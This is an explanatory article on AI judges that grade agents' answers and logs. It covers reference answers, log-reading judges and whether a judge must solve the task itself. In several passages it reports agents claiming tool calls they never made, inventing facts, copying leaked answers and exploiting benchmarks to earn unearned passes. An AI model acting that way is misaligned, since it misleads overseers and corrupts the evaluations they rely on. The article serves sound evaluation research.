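# Must an AI judge solve the task itself to check an agent's answer?

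## How AI judges grade agents, and where the question arises

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps with tools. It can search the web or run code, and it chooses each step based on earlier results. People can check whether the agent got the task right, but this is slow and expensive, so developers give much of the grading to another AI system, called the judge. The judge receives the task and the agent's work and returns a verdict, often just pass or fail. Judges sometimes mark a wrong answer correct (a false pass) or a correct answer wrong (a false fail).

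Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers who build such tests, divides graders into code, models and people. Code can compare two strings or run a test suite. It is fast and cheap, but it fails valid answers that come in an unexpected form. A model grader, or AI judge, can handle free-form answers, but its verdicts vary from run to run and developers have to calibrate it against human graders.

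A judge may receive the agent's log as well as its answer. The log, which papers also call a transcript, trace or trajectory, records the agent's plans, tool calls, results and reasoning. It is distinct from the outcome. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent's log ends by announcing a booking, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A research question has no such database record to check. Its answer must match a fact about the world, and the best available evidence for that fact is usually a few web pages, which the agent may not have read properly.

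### A question in five hops

Many research questions are multi-hop: each step, or hop, needs the result of the step before. GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, contains a compact example. It concerns *Pie Menus or Linear Menus, Which Is Better?* (2015), a paper on the design of computer menus. One of the paper's authors had published before. What was the title of that author's first paper? To answer, an agent has to:

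1. find the 2015 paper;
2. list its authors;
3. see which of them had earlier papers;
4. list that author's papers;
5. pick the earliest and report its title.

The start is easy, because a university library record names the authors, Murano and Khan. That record does not list their earlier publications, so the agent has to find publication lists and decide whether they are complete. An agent that picks the wrong author at hop three can do every later step correctly and still report a wrong title, and the error cannot be seen from the title alone.

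*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) avoids the need for a judge to solve the task by supplying the answers in advance. Each of its 466 questions has one short correct answer, which is a few words, a number or a list. A program compares the agent's answer with this reference answer and accepts a near-exact match. The questions come in three levels. Those in the lowest level take at most about five steps, while those in the highest may take any number of steps and tools.

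Comparing an agent's answer with the reference answer takes no intelligence, but somebody had to produce the reference. The writer of each question answered it, two more annotators answered it independently, and the team included the question when all three agreed. About 68% of the questions passed without changes, and the team repaired or dropped the rest. Mialon and colleagues estimate that the whole process took two hours of annotator time per question. Because three people had already worked through the steps, nobody has to repeat them at grading time. The same paper includes the remark that "it is often faster to verify than to independently derive the answer", but the judge it refers to also has the reference answer.

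When GAIA came out, people answered 92% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 with plugins managed 15%. The top entry on its public leaderboard, a June 2026 system that combines several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, now scores 93.36% on the test questions overall and 97.85% on the easiest level. The maintainers have closed the leaderboard for the public validation questions because it was no longer informative. So there are now AI systems that could answer a question like the pie-menu one, and they might therefore be asked to grade an agent's answer by first answering the question themselves.

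### Why there may be no reference answer

Most questions people ask agents are new. People ask because they do not know the answer, and nobody has spent two hours preparing one.

Correct answers also change over time. GAIA's question writers guarded against this by fixing dates. One question about the butterfat in ice cream relies on federal standards as Wikipedia reported them in 2020, and one about astronauts' time in space is set as of August 2023. Ordinary users seldom specify dates this way. *LiveSearch* (2026), a benchmark of financial search, notes that static reference answers go out of date silently, and *DR-Arena* (2026) adds that an outdated key penalises the agent that found the fresh evidence.

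*EverydayBench* (2026) gives an idea of how quickly answers go out of date. Its judge checks each claim an agent makes against the live version of the page the agent cited. The researchers repeatedly graded the same set of agent outputs, covering 77 tasks. The mean score was 68.98% at first, 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. They attribute the fall to changes in prices, review counts and availability on the web. Some of it could be noise in the judge. These everyday tasks also rely heavily on facts that change quickly. The answer to the pie-menu question would go out of date far more slowly, because it changes only if someone finds an older paper.

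A reference answer can also stop being useful while it is still true. Once it is online, an agent with a search engine can find it instead of working it out, and a model may have memorised it in training. GAIA's maintainers ask people not to repost the public questions. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026) goes further and tests agents in an artificial environment whose designers control the facts. *LiveSearch* keeps its questions fixed and refreshes the answers from professional data, while *DR-Arena* generates tasks and answers together from the live web. These measures help people who design benchmarks, but they do little for someone asking an agent a question that no benchmark contains.

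Developers also use AI judges in training. In reinforcement fine-tuning, as OpenAI describes it, a separate model grades the outputs of the model being trained, and those grades steer what the trained model learns. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate a computer through its screen, describes a judge that helps select which of the agent's runs to learn from. The NorthCUA developers used a judge because checking programs are hard to write when correctness depends on a document's content or presentation. If the task was to export a document as a PDF, for example, the judge opens the PDF and compares it with the source. A false pass inflates the score in a benchmark, but it does more damage in training because the agent learns from it.

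*Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) tested judges with and without a reference. Agents wrote code to convert neuroscience datasets, and judges rated the decisions in that code. Some judges received the researchers' own solution and a document explaining its choices, while others had to assess the decisions on their merits. The researchers concluded that a judge can provide a useful score when a reference is available; how a judge should work without one is a harder problem.

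### Passive judges and tool-using judges

One possibility is that it simply reads and decides. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write this arrangement as

$$\hat{y} = J_{\text{LLM}}(x, C)$$

where *x* is the item under evaluation, *C* is the context that comes with it (a grading rubric, worked examples, a reference answer if there is one) and *ŷ* is the verdict. This is a passive judge. It has *x*, *C* and whatever it remembers from training, and it cannot add to them before it decides. With a reference answer in *C*, the pie-menu question is trivial to grade. Without one, the judge has a title, perhaps a log, and its memory of what two researchers published and when.

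The survey describes two ways such a packet of text can be incomplete. It may omit the state of something outside it, such as a file, a database record or a live web page. It may also lack facts that the verdict depends on and that the judge doesn't have in memory, such as whether a drug dosage agrees with current prescribing information. In both cases the judge falls back on what seems plausible.

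The alternative is a judge that can go and look. In the survey's notation it works in a loop:

$$s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

The state *s<sub>t</sub>* is all the information the judge has after *t* checks, and *s*<sub>0</sub> holds the item and any starting context. The policy π chooses an action *a<sub>t</sub>*, such as opening a page. The function *u* adds the result *o<sub>t</sub>* to the state, and the loop repeats. After *T* rounds, the function *g* turns the final state into a verdict, *ŷ* = *g*(*s<sub>T</sub>*). For the pie-menu question, *s*<sub>0</sub> might contain the question, the agent's title and its log. The judge opens the library record and finds two names, which *u* adds to the state to give *s*<sub>1</sub>. The next action might be a search for earlier papers by one of those two people.

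You et al. call any judge of this general type an Agent-as-a-Judge, and they define the type by checking, with or without tools. Judges that read and answer one another's critiques qualify, even if none of them opens a web page. A judge that performs a fixed lookup before its verdict also qualifies, provided it uses the result. Several copies of a model that score an answer independently and then vote do not qualify, because no copy has checked anything in particular. For web research, the relevant judges in this class are those that use tools to search, open pages, run code or inspect files before they decide.

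*AJ-Bench* (2026) includes the prompt for an AI judge. The judge receives the task description, a summary of what the agent did, and a statement that the agent claims to have finished. It must then use its tools to inspect the current state of the environment, check that the expected outputs exist and are correct, and return a pass or a fail.

The equations and the prompt don't determine how much of the task the judge does. The definition allows a policy that opens one page and stops, as well as one that repeats all five hops. A browser lets the judge solve the task itself, but that doesn't establish whether it has to.

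### What "solve the task" can mean

Bhonsle, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Eval Judge*, concluded that it does, after their own judge trusted an agent's log and passed a wrong answer to the pie-menu question. In their view a judge has to perform the task itself if it is to validate answers concretely. That could mean any of these:

- The judge must be able to solve the task. Give it the pie-menu question cold, with a browser, and it would normally come back with the right title. This is a fact about the judge's competence, and it holds or fails whether or not the judge uses that competence while grading.
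- The judge must actually solve the task. For this particular question it goes through the hops, arrives at a title of its own and compares that title with the agent's. This is re-derivation, and the judge may have the agent's log open while it works.
- The judge must solve the task without the agent's work. It completes its own answer before it sees the agent's answer or log, which makes the re-derivation blind.

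These are easy to confuse, but one can be true without another. A judge that could solve the task may just skim the log and pass the answer. A judge that could not have identified the right author alone may do so by following the agent's links, so re-deriving the answer with the log in hand is poor evidence that the judge could solve the task unaided. The *AJ-Bench* judge could redo an entire task and its work would still not be blind, because its prompt starts with a summary of what the agent did. A judge can also work through every hop but get one wrong, and it may well then fail a correct answer.

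The demands also have different drawbacks. If judges must be more capable than the agents they grade, then, as Mialon and colleagues objected in 2023, model-based grading cannot be used on new state-of-the-art models. Being able to solve the task is a weaker requirement, since an equally capable judge would meet it. Re-deriving the answer means doing the research roughly twice. People needed between 6 minutes for GAIA's simplest questions and 17 for its most complex. A judge that re-derives the answer blind also can't use the agent's leads, including the good ones.

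The wish to keep the judge and the agent separate counts against all three. Bhonsle and colleagues barred their judge from solving tasks directly "to preserve a clear distinction" from the agent. An engineer at Anthropic, describing a system that builds software over several hours, gives a practical reason for some separation of this kind. Agents that grade their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. Giving the grading to a separate agent helped, but that agent still tended to grade AI-written output generously and needed several rounds of adjustment before its verdicts were reasonable.

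That judge clicked through the finished application as a user would and did not have to build one. A judge that redoes web research, however, does the same kind of work as the agent, quite possibly with the same search engine and underlying model. If both choose the wrong author at the third hop, they may well report the same wrong title, in which case the judge will pass the answer.

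## What an agent's log can and cannot prove

A judge might avoid repeating the research by reading the agent's log to check that the agent opened sensible pages and that its answer matches what they contained. Bhonsle and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, built their Auto-Eval Judge on this idea in August 2025.

### How the Auto-Eval Judge reads a log

The agent in their study was Magentic-One, a general-purpose system in which a planner directs other models that browse the web, write code and run it. The judge used GPT-4o. It received the task and the agent's log, without a reference answer, and went through five steps:

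1. A language model turns the task into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, each covering one explicit requirement. It then deletes questions that are redundant or only loosely related to the task.
2. The log usually runs to more than 2,000 lines, so the system cuts it into chunks of 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and summarises each chunk.
3. For each checklist question, a small ranking model selects the chunks whose summaries look relevant. A language model then copies out the passages that seem to answer the question. The researchers call these passages "proofs".
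4. The judge decides what each question requires. If a question needs facts from outside the log, or work with code, it goes to Magentic-One, the same software as the agent, which can search the web and run programs. Otherwise a language model answers it from the proofs in one call.
5. A language model reads the checklist, the proofs and the individual results, and returns a single yes or no.

This judge accepted the wrong title on the pie-menu question. Bhonsle and colleagues describe it as "essentially trusting the validity of those logs". The case persuaded them that a judge must do the task itself, although they had not allowed their own judge to do this.

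One failure is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. In this case, proofs taken from the agent's own log were not enough to catch the error, but a judge that opened a second list of the author's papers might have caught it without redoing the other hops.

The design did include a way out of the log, since step 4 sends some questions to the web. That only helps if the judge recognises that a question needs outside facts, and in an example from the paper's appendix it did not. The task asked which city holds some Vietnamese specimens that the entomologist Kuznetzov described, and it asked for the name "without abbreviations". The agent answered "St. Petersburg". The judge's checklist had three questions:

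- Did the agent give a city name? Yes.
- Did it avoid abbreviations? No, because "St." is short for "Saint".
- Did it identify the city where the specimens ended up? Yes, because a passage in the log placed Kuznetzov's material in a collection that the judge located in St. Petersburg.

The judge's overall verdict was no, solely because of the abbreviation, which is defensible given the instruction. But the judge treated the log as enough to settle the question about the specimens and did not search for anything. If the agent had given the full name of the wrong city, with a matching passage, the answer would presumably have passed.

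The example also has a weakness the researchers found elsewhere. One of the proofs for the first question is a line from the agent's plan to extract the relevant sections once it has found the paper. When the retrieval step picks up a line like this, the checking step can treat the plan as evidence that the agent carried it out.

Checklists can also be wrong. One task casts the agent as the vampire hunter Van Helsing and sends him to investigate a village. The judge's questions included whether the AI agent had travelled there, although the journey was only part of the role.

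### Twenty-six tasks against twenty-four

Bhonsle and colleagues tested the judge on 42 of GAIA's easiest questions, leaving out those with attachments. They balanced the set so that the agent had succeeded on 21 and failed on 21. Human graders determined success or failure using GAIA's reference answers. As a baseline, the researchers gave GPT-4o only the task and the agent's final output.

The Auto-Eval Judge agreed with the humans on 26 of 42 tasks (61.90%) and the baseline on 24 (57.14%), a gap that could easily be chance. A judge that passed every answer would have agreed with the humans on 21.

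The paper also reports recall (the share of right answers that a judge passes), specificity (the share of wrong answers that it fails) and precision (the share of its passes that are right). These figures make it possible to work back to the underlying counts:

| | Right answers passed | Wrong answers failed | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, final output only | 14 of 23 | 10 of 19 | 24 of 42 |
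| Auto-Eval Judge, log | 14 of 21 | 12 of 21 | 26 of 42 |

The rows are inconsistent. The researchers state that the set has 21 right answers and 21 wrong ones, but the baseline's figures fit 23 right and 19 wrong. The judge's recall and specificity do fit 21 of each, but they imply nine false passes and therefore a precision of 14/23, or 60.87%, rather than the 66.67% the paper reports.

The second test, on 38 programming tasks from BigCodeBench, has a similar problem. The paper reports that the judge agreed with the humans on 73.68% of tasks and the baseline on 63.16%, but it also gives the baseline a recall of 100%. If the baseline passed all 28 successful runs, it agreed with the humans on at least 28 of the 38 tasks, which is already 73.68%. The baseline's other ratios suggest that it agreed on 30, which would put it ahead of the judge.

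So there is no good evidence here that reading the log helped. Both systems used GPT-4o, which is far weaker than current models, and a better model would probably extract better proofs and stop mistaking plans for actions. But it might still accept the pie-menu answer, because if a log consistently supports the wrong title, a more careful reader will find the same support.

### An honest log with a false answer

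A judge reading a log could be trying to answer any of these questions:

- Did the step happen? The agent may describe a calculation that it never ran.
- Does the answer follow from the log? The judge compares the answer with the pages and results that the log contains.
- Is the answer true? This depends on the world, and the log covers only the part of it that the agent looked at.

Agents sometimes report steps they never took. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, found that OpenAI's o3-mini would report using a code interpreter or gathering data when it had not. A judge has a good chance of catching this if the software around the agent keeps its own record of tool calls, because the invented call will be missing from that record.

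A log can also record every step accurately and still end in a false answer. Suppose the agent is looking for the first paper by one of the pie-menu authors. It might open the profile of a different researcher with the same name. It might find the right person's university page, which lists only the papers written since that person arrived, and report the oldest one there. Or it might find a complete list and misread the dates.

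Of the three errors, the judge can detect only the misreading from the log, and only if the log includes the text of the page. In the other two cases, the answer follows from what the agent read. Nothing in the log indicates that another researcher has that name or that the list starts late, so the judge would have to check other sources to find out.

Gritta and colleagues report a case in which an agent followed good procedure but got the wrong answer. They wrote checklists for 15 GAIA questions and five new ones, and a judge marked whether each agent had followed the recommended steps. One of the new questions was how many points Formula One drivers over 28 scored in total in a particular race. To answer it, an agent had to identify a race from a remark by Kimi Räikkönen, find the next race on the calendar, get the results and check the drivers' ages.

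GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 out of 100 for procedure, the highest of the three agents, but picked the wrong drivers and got the total wrong. GPT-4.1 got the right total but scored 84, losing marks for adding up the points itself instead of running code. o3-mini skipped the race calendar, made up the next race and scored 25.

On these checklists the best judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with human graders on more than 95% of items, which is impressive given that some logs ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens. But the people who wrote the checklists had already solved the tasks. The Formula One checklist names the correct race and the five drivers who count, so the judge had something close to a reference answer for each hop. It mostly had to check whether those facts and tool calls appeared in the log, which is much easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar claim is true.

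### What the log adds when the procedure is known

Logs are far more useful for catching faults in procedure. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this on a simulated customer-support desk, whose written rules require the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy and confirm eligibility before refunding exactly the authorised amount. A script produced 100 correct runs. Mohammadi then made 300 faulty runs, each by changing one thing in a correct run, such as skipping the eligibility check. All 400 labels are exact because the faults are deliberate.

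In four of the six fault types, the agent's final reply is the same as in the correct run, so a judge that sees only the customer's request and the reply cannot detect the fault. A 14-billion-parameter model given only that information still flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type.

It was flagging the correct runs just as often. For example, it objected to 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, so any fault that Mohammadi put into such a refund had a good chance of looking as though the judge had caught it. To remove this effect, he compared each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

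$$\Delta = \text{share of faulty runs flagged} - \text{share of their clean originals flagged}$$

The judge given only the reply had a Δ of zero on all four types. The same model, given every step and told to check each one, flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs, so its Δ was 1. With only 100 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

The results depended on the instructions as well as the log. When the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, Δ on these faults fell to 0.69. The model still caught every refund that the agent had issued without the check or for the wrong amount, but it missed most cases where the agent had called the wrong tool.

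In 50 runs, Mohammadi added an invented promise to an otherwise correct reply, and the step-by-step judge missed it in 41 of them. The judge caught one wording, an apology with a voucher, all eight times, but caught the other three wordings only once in 42 runs. In one case, the reply stated that the agent had cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appears in the log. The judge checked all six steps, found no fault with them and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. A majority vote of three attempts tripled the cost without a measurable improvement, because the attempts mostly missed the same things.

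The step-by-step judge also did worse on mistakes that an agent made by itself than on planted ones. Mohammadi had a language model handle 60 support cases, and a rule-based checker found fault with 13 of them. The judge flagged six of the 13. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and written a reply that sounded like a resolution. The sample is small, and the same model was both agent and judge, but near-perfect detection of planted faults doesn't guarantee that a judge will detect natural ones equally reliably.

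Judging an answer from the log is also much easier at the support desk than on the web. The judge has the rules, and the eligibility tool's answers are correct by design, so if the agent follows the procedure and reports the results accurately, its answer is true. On the web, no rulebook lists the right steps for finding someone's first paper, and a page can be incomplete or wrong.

### Support and truth in research tasks

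Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, measured support and correctness separately. They asked three models 160 questions about where a function or class is defined in public Python projects. The models could list folders and open files. A fixed rule then decided whether the log supported the answer: every file, function and other identifier in the answer had to match something in the files that the agent had opened. The researchers checked correctness against reference answers. With the standard prompt, the results were:

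| Model | Right and supported | Right, unsupported | Wrong but supported | Wrong, unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.4% | 7.5% | 48.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.0% | 49.7% | 0.0% | 50.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 48.8% | 1.6% | 49.7% |

For the two larger models, a judge that accepted only supported answers would have rejected every correct one. For the smallest model, about 7% of supported answers were correct, compared with about 16% of unsupported ones.

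Many of those supported mistakes came from opening the wrong file. An agent would read a project's main file and name it as the function's location, although the function was somewhere else. The agent had read the file it named, so its answer satisfied the rule.

The rule is crude, which accounts for part of the pattern. One stray name in a long answer is enough to fail it, while "I don't know" passes because it contains no names to check. The rule also ignores folder listings, so an agent that guessed a location correctly from the file names counts as unsupported. Elkoussy and Perez suspect that the larger models were answering from memory. That may be partly right, but their breakdown by popularity doesn't fit it well. With the standard prompt, the models were right 52% of the time on obscure projects and 24% on famous ones, which they would be more likely to remember. (The paper's main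 text describes this trend the other way round.)

The researchers also used another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as a judge with and without the log. With the log, its task was to check whether the log supported every claim in the answer. It accepted 6.4% of answers, while the fixed rule accepted 20.9%. Without the log, its task was to judge whether the answer was correct. Because these tasks differ, comparing the results can't show whether a log makes a judge better at recognising correct answers.

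Without the log, 87.5% of the Qwen3.5-397B answers that this judge passed were right, so the judge's memory of common code libraries was some help. Of the Qwen3.5-9B answers it passed, 11.5% were right. About 11% of all that model's answers were right, so a pass was almost no evidence that an answer was right. The small model's mistakes were evidently plausible enough to get past the judge.

The most direct evidence on web research comes from *DeReAct* (Vohra, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which had Claude Opus 4.7 read agents' complete logs from GAIA tasks without the reference answers. The judge had to decide whether the final answer followed from information in the log, and the prompt told it to assess the process and ignore factual correctness. The researchers then compared its verdicts with GAIA's answers.

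When Claude Opus 4.5 ran as an ordinary agent, the judge found complete evidence for 80.0% of the right answers and 29.8% of the wrong ones, so a fully supported answer is more likely to be right. About 63% of the answers in this set were right. These rates imply that if a judge passed every fully supported answer and rejected the rest, about 18% of the answers it passed would be wrong. It would also reject a fifth of the right answers.

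The same test is less reliable for a weaker agent, which produces more wrong answers that can pass it. Qwen3-Coder-480B was right about 35% of the time. By the same calculation, about 68% of its supported answers were right.

Vohra and colleagues tried to make agents gather better evidence by requiring a separate model to confirm that the evidence is sufficient before the agent may stop. With Opus 4.5 as the agent, this raised the share of answers with complete evidence from 61.3% to 69.7%, while accuracy barely changed, from 61.6% to 62.6%. Among the wrong answers, the share with complete evidence rose from 29.8% to 44.6%. This is an improvement if the aim is an agent whose work people can follow, but it makes the task harder for a judge that relies on the log, because more of the wrong answers now look well researched.

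### Right answers from guesses and leaks

A log can also show that an agent reached a right answer with little help from its research. In the logs that Vohra and colleagues examined, Opus 4.5 stated that it was guessing or unsure in 47.0% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer and 5.6% of those that ended in a right one. By the same calculation as before, about one in six of the runs with such a statement ended in a right answer. A judge can look for these statements with little effort, but this check will miss a guess that the agent presents with confidence.

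How much guessing matters depends on the question. An agent could plausibly guess the name of a city with a large zoological collection, but it is very unlikely to guess the title of somebody's first paper. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes instructions for a judge to rate the risk of guessing from 0 to 3. A task gets a 2 if guessing would succeed at least about 10% of the time, and a 3 only if the log also contains clear evidence that the agent guessed the answer.

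An agent may also have found a leaked answer. When Gritta and colleagues ran agents on GAIA, some retrieved full or partial answers that were available online. This was one reason the researchers wrote five new questions.

The largest study of this kind mostly covers software tasks. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, collected 3,810 runs that had already passed their benchmarks and checked whether the agents had earned those passes. A program first scanned each log for warning signs, such as a command that reads a project's version history, which might contain the official solution. A language model then labeled the pass as legitimate or unearned, and a second model tried to overturn that label. To call a pass a deliberate exploit, the judges needed evidence showing what the agent did, that it acted knowingly, and that its action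 affected the grade or was meant to.

On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, 24% of Claude Opus 4.7's passes involved a confirmed exploit. The share rose to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it fell from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Test conditions varied, so the figures are only a rough guide to how the models differ.

Two of the researchers also labelled 39 of the logs by hand. They gave the same label to 31, and the automated judges matched them on all 31. The eight logs the researchers disagreed on are probably harder, so the judges' real accuracy may be lower.

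Some unearned passes involve no cheating. *AgentLens* (2026) identifies 122 "lucky passes" in coding runs, where the agent's patch passed despite a poor process. Often the agent had tried one thing after another until something worked, or had written a partial fix whose gaps the visible tests missed. Lucky passes made up between 0.5% and 23.2% of successful runs, depending on the model.

In both of these studies, a test suite had already accepted the result, and the judge read the log to see how the agent produced it. Whether the agent's method matters depends on why someone is grading. A developer who is measuring or training an agent needs to know if it copied the answer, because copying won't help on the next task. Someone who only wants the title of that first paper can accept a leaked answer if it is correct. But a new question has no test suite to confirm that the answer is correct.

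## Whether a judge must be able to solve what it grades

An accurate log can still lead to a false answer, so a judge needs something besides the log to decide whether the answer is true. One candidate is the judge's own ability to answer the question. The argument for requiring that ability has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To tell a right answer from a wrong one, a judge needs the knowledge it would need to answer the question.
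2. A judge that cannot answer the question lacks that knowledge.
3. So its verdicts on that question are unreliable.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compares the judge to a student, who shouldn't grade an exam question they can't answer unless they have an answer key. That exception weakens the second premise, that a judge must be able to solve what it grades, because a student with a key has the answer without being able to work it out.

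The first premise is also too strong. Some answers are easier to check than to find, and some are obviously wrong, such as a date when the question asked for a title. But if an agent answers the pie-menu question with a plausible title, a judge that has only the text and its own memory seems to need the same knowledge the agent needed to answer correctly.

### Grading questions that the judge got wrong

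Krumdick and colleagues tested this on 200 questions. Forty were maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older set of test conversations, and 160 were new questions about business and finance. Six models answered every question, producing 1,200 responses. Three analysts who could see a verified solution labelled each response, and the researchers dropped the 13% of cases without a clear consensus.

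Five of the six models then served as judges. Each graded the responses with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, and with a human-written reference. The judges had already answered the same questions, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong.

Raw agreement with the analysts would be misleading here. If 80% of responses are right, a judge that passes a random 80% of them will agree with the analysts 68% of the time. The researchers therefore used Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance would produce:

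$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of responses on which judge and analysts agree, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each side answers "correct". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The latest version of the paper, from April 2026, gives these values:

| Judge | Judge's own attempt | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
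|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | right | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
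| Yi 1.5 34B | wrong | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o's verdicts on questions it had missed scored 0.16 (±0.14), barely better than chance. With a human-written reference, the same judge reached 0.81 on the same responses. (The first version of the paper had 0.21, 0.24 and 0.67 in that row, which is the same pattern.) So GPT-4o could compare a response with a correct solution, but without the reference it didn't have one, because its own answers were wrong.

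Comparing the "right" and "wrong" rows is harder to interpret because kappa shifts with the mix of right and wrong responses. The questions GPT-4o missed are presumably harder, so the other models probably got more of them wrong too. With the human-written reference, GPT-4o agreed with the analysts more on the questions it had missed than on those it had answered correctly, which is unlikely to be because it knew more about the questions it missed.

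The analysts' instructions also favour a judge that has the reference. The analysts had to treat the reference as correct and mark a response wrong if its intermediate steps disagreed with it. Some of the increase from 0.16 to 0.81 therefore probably comes from the judge having the analysts' grading standard as well as the answer.

The "wrong" rows are also based on a single attempt at each question. A model that misses a question once may get it right the next time, so these rows may include questions the judge is able to solve.

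### Why solving and judging can look unrelated

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that a model's ability to judge is "largely independent" of its ability to answer. They tested 11 judges on 21 tasks, including maths word problems and multiple-choice exam questions in 14 subjects. The judges graded answers from three other, generally weaker models. Each judge also answered every question itself.

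Their raw results look much like those of Krumdick and colleagues. As a judge on MMLU Pro, the set of exam questions, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 88.75 on questions it had answered correctly and 32.74 on the rest.

A judge can produce a gap like this by passing every answer. Hard questions tend to be hard for both the agent and the judge, so suppose the agent is right on 80% of the questions the judge can answer and 20% of those it can't. A judge that passed everything would then score 88.9 on the first group and 33.3 on the second, almost the same as the reported scores. The 80% and 20% are invented, but the actual judges were lenient. On MMLU Pro, the share of answers each judge passed was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were right.

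To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues recorded three yes-or-no facts for each question: whether the judge answered it correctly (*G*), whether the judge's verdict was correct (*J*), and whether the agent's answer was correct (*A*). They then calculated the partial correlation between *G* and *J*, which takes out the linear influence of *A*:

$$r_{GJ\mid A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\,r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{GA}^2)(1 - r_{JA}^2)}}$$

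Each *r* on the right is an ordinary correlation between two of the facts. The paper's main results cover 11 judges on three datasets. Of the 33 partial correlations in those results, 25 were below 0.3 and none reached 0.5.

"Largely independent" still seems too strong. All 33 correlations are positive, and the 0.28 for Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU Pro is not small in practice. If a judge answered half the questions correctly and gave the correct verdict on half, an ordinary correlation of 0.28 would mean that it gave the correct verdict on 64% of the questions it could answer and 36% of those it couldn't. On the maths problems, the best judges answered almost every question correctly, which leaves very few wrong answers from which to estimate a correlation.

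Lin and colleagues then gave each judge its own earlier answer as the reference. The correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 exceeded 0.5. Part of this increase follows from the method, because a judge that compares the agent's answer with its own wrong answer will fail an agent that was right. On MMLU Pro, the method beat ordinary grading only for judges that could answer more than about half of the questions, and the researchers expect this threshold to differ elsewhere.

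The two papers don't really conflict. In both, judges did worse on questions they could not answer. Krumdick and colleagues measured how well judges grade the questions they missed, while Lin and colleagues measured how well solving a question predicts a correct verdict on it, whatever the agent answered. Leniency alone can't explain the result from Krumdick and colleagues, because a judge that passes every answer has a kappa of zero both on the questions it got right and on those it missed. Giving judges their own answers as references had less consistent effects. It strengthened the link between solving a question and judging it correctly in the study by Lin and colleagues, but in the other study the gap between questions the judge got right and those it missed widened for GPT-4o and Yi 1.5 34B and narrowed for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

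The second study also provides evidence that being able to solve a question is not enough to grade it reliably. On the MMLU Pro questions that the judge had answered correctly and the agent had not, even a strong judge such as Llama 3.1 405B scored only about 60%, often passing the agent's wrong answer. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the judges' sensitivity to the response they are grading. Requiring judges to be able to solve the task would not have prevented these errors, but requiring them to solve it before grading might have.

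### A strong judge without the facts

The judges in both studies are old, and a current model might do better. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. They computed every reference answer from a database of 45,441 experimental records. Six question-answering systems, all built on the much weaker Qwen3-14B, produced 4,530 answers, about 20% of them right.

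Opus 5.5 graded all of them under three conditions:

| What the judge had | Kappa | Right answers failed | Wrong answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 0.557 | 30.7% | 11.1% |
| Also the retrieved passages and any database queries | 0.576 | 33.2% | 8.9% |
| Reference answer and permitted margin of error | 0.982 | 2.3% | 0.1% |

In the first condition, Opus 5.5 passed 11.1% of the wrong answers. Because most answers were wrong, these made up about 38% of all the answers it passed.

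With the retrieved passages, the judge's verdicts implied that the systems were right 20.8% of the time, close to the true figure of 20.4%. But the judge had failed a third of the right answers, and the totals nearly matched only because it had also passed enough wrong ones to make up for them. A developer could have used the overall score, which was accurate by accident, but could not have relied on the individual verdicts.

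So a judge can be far more capable than the agent and still be unreliable. Many of these questions ask for something like the median efficiency across dozens or hundreds of papers, but the judge had at most eight passages. Opus 5.5 could presumably have written a suitable database query, but it had no database to run it on. On questions about trends or comparisons between materials, its kappa without a reference was 0.09 or lower.

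A judge may therefore be unable to solve a task because it lacks the skill to work out the answer or because it lacks the facts, and the second premise doesn't distinguish between the two. A better model helps when the judge lacks skill. In the pie-menu question it mostly lacks facts, since it can't work out the title of somebody's first paper without a list of what that person published.

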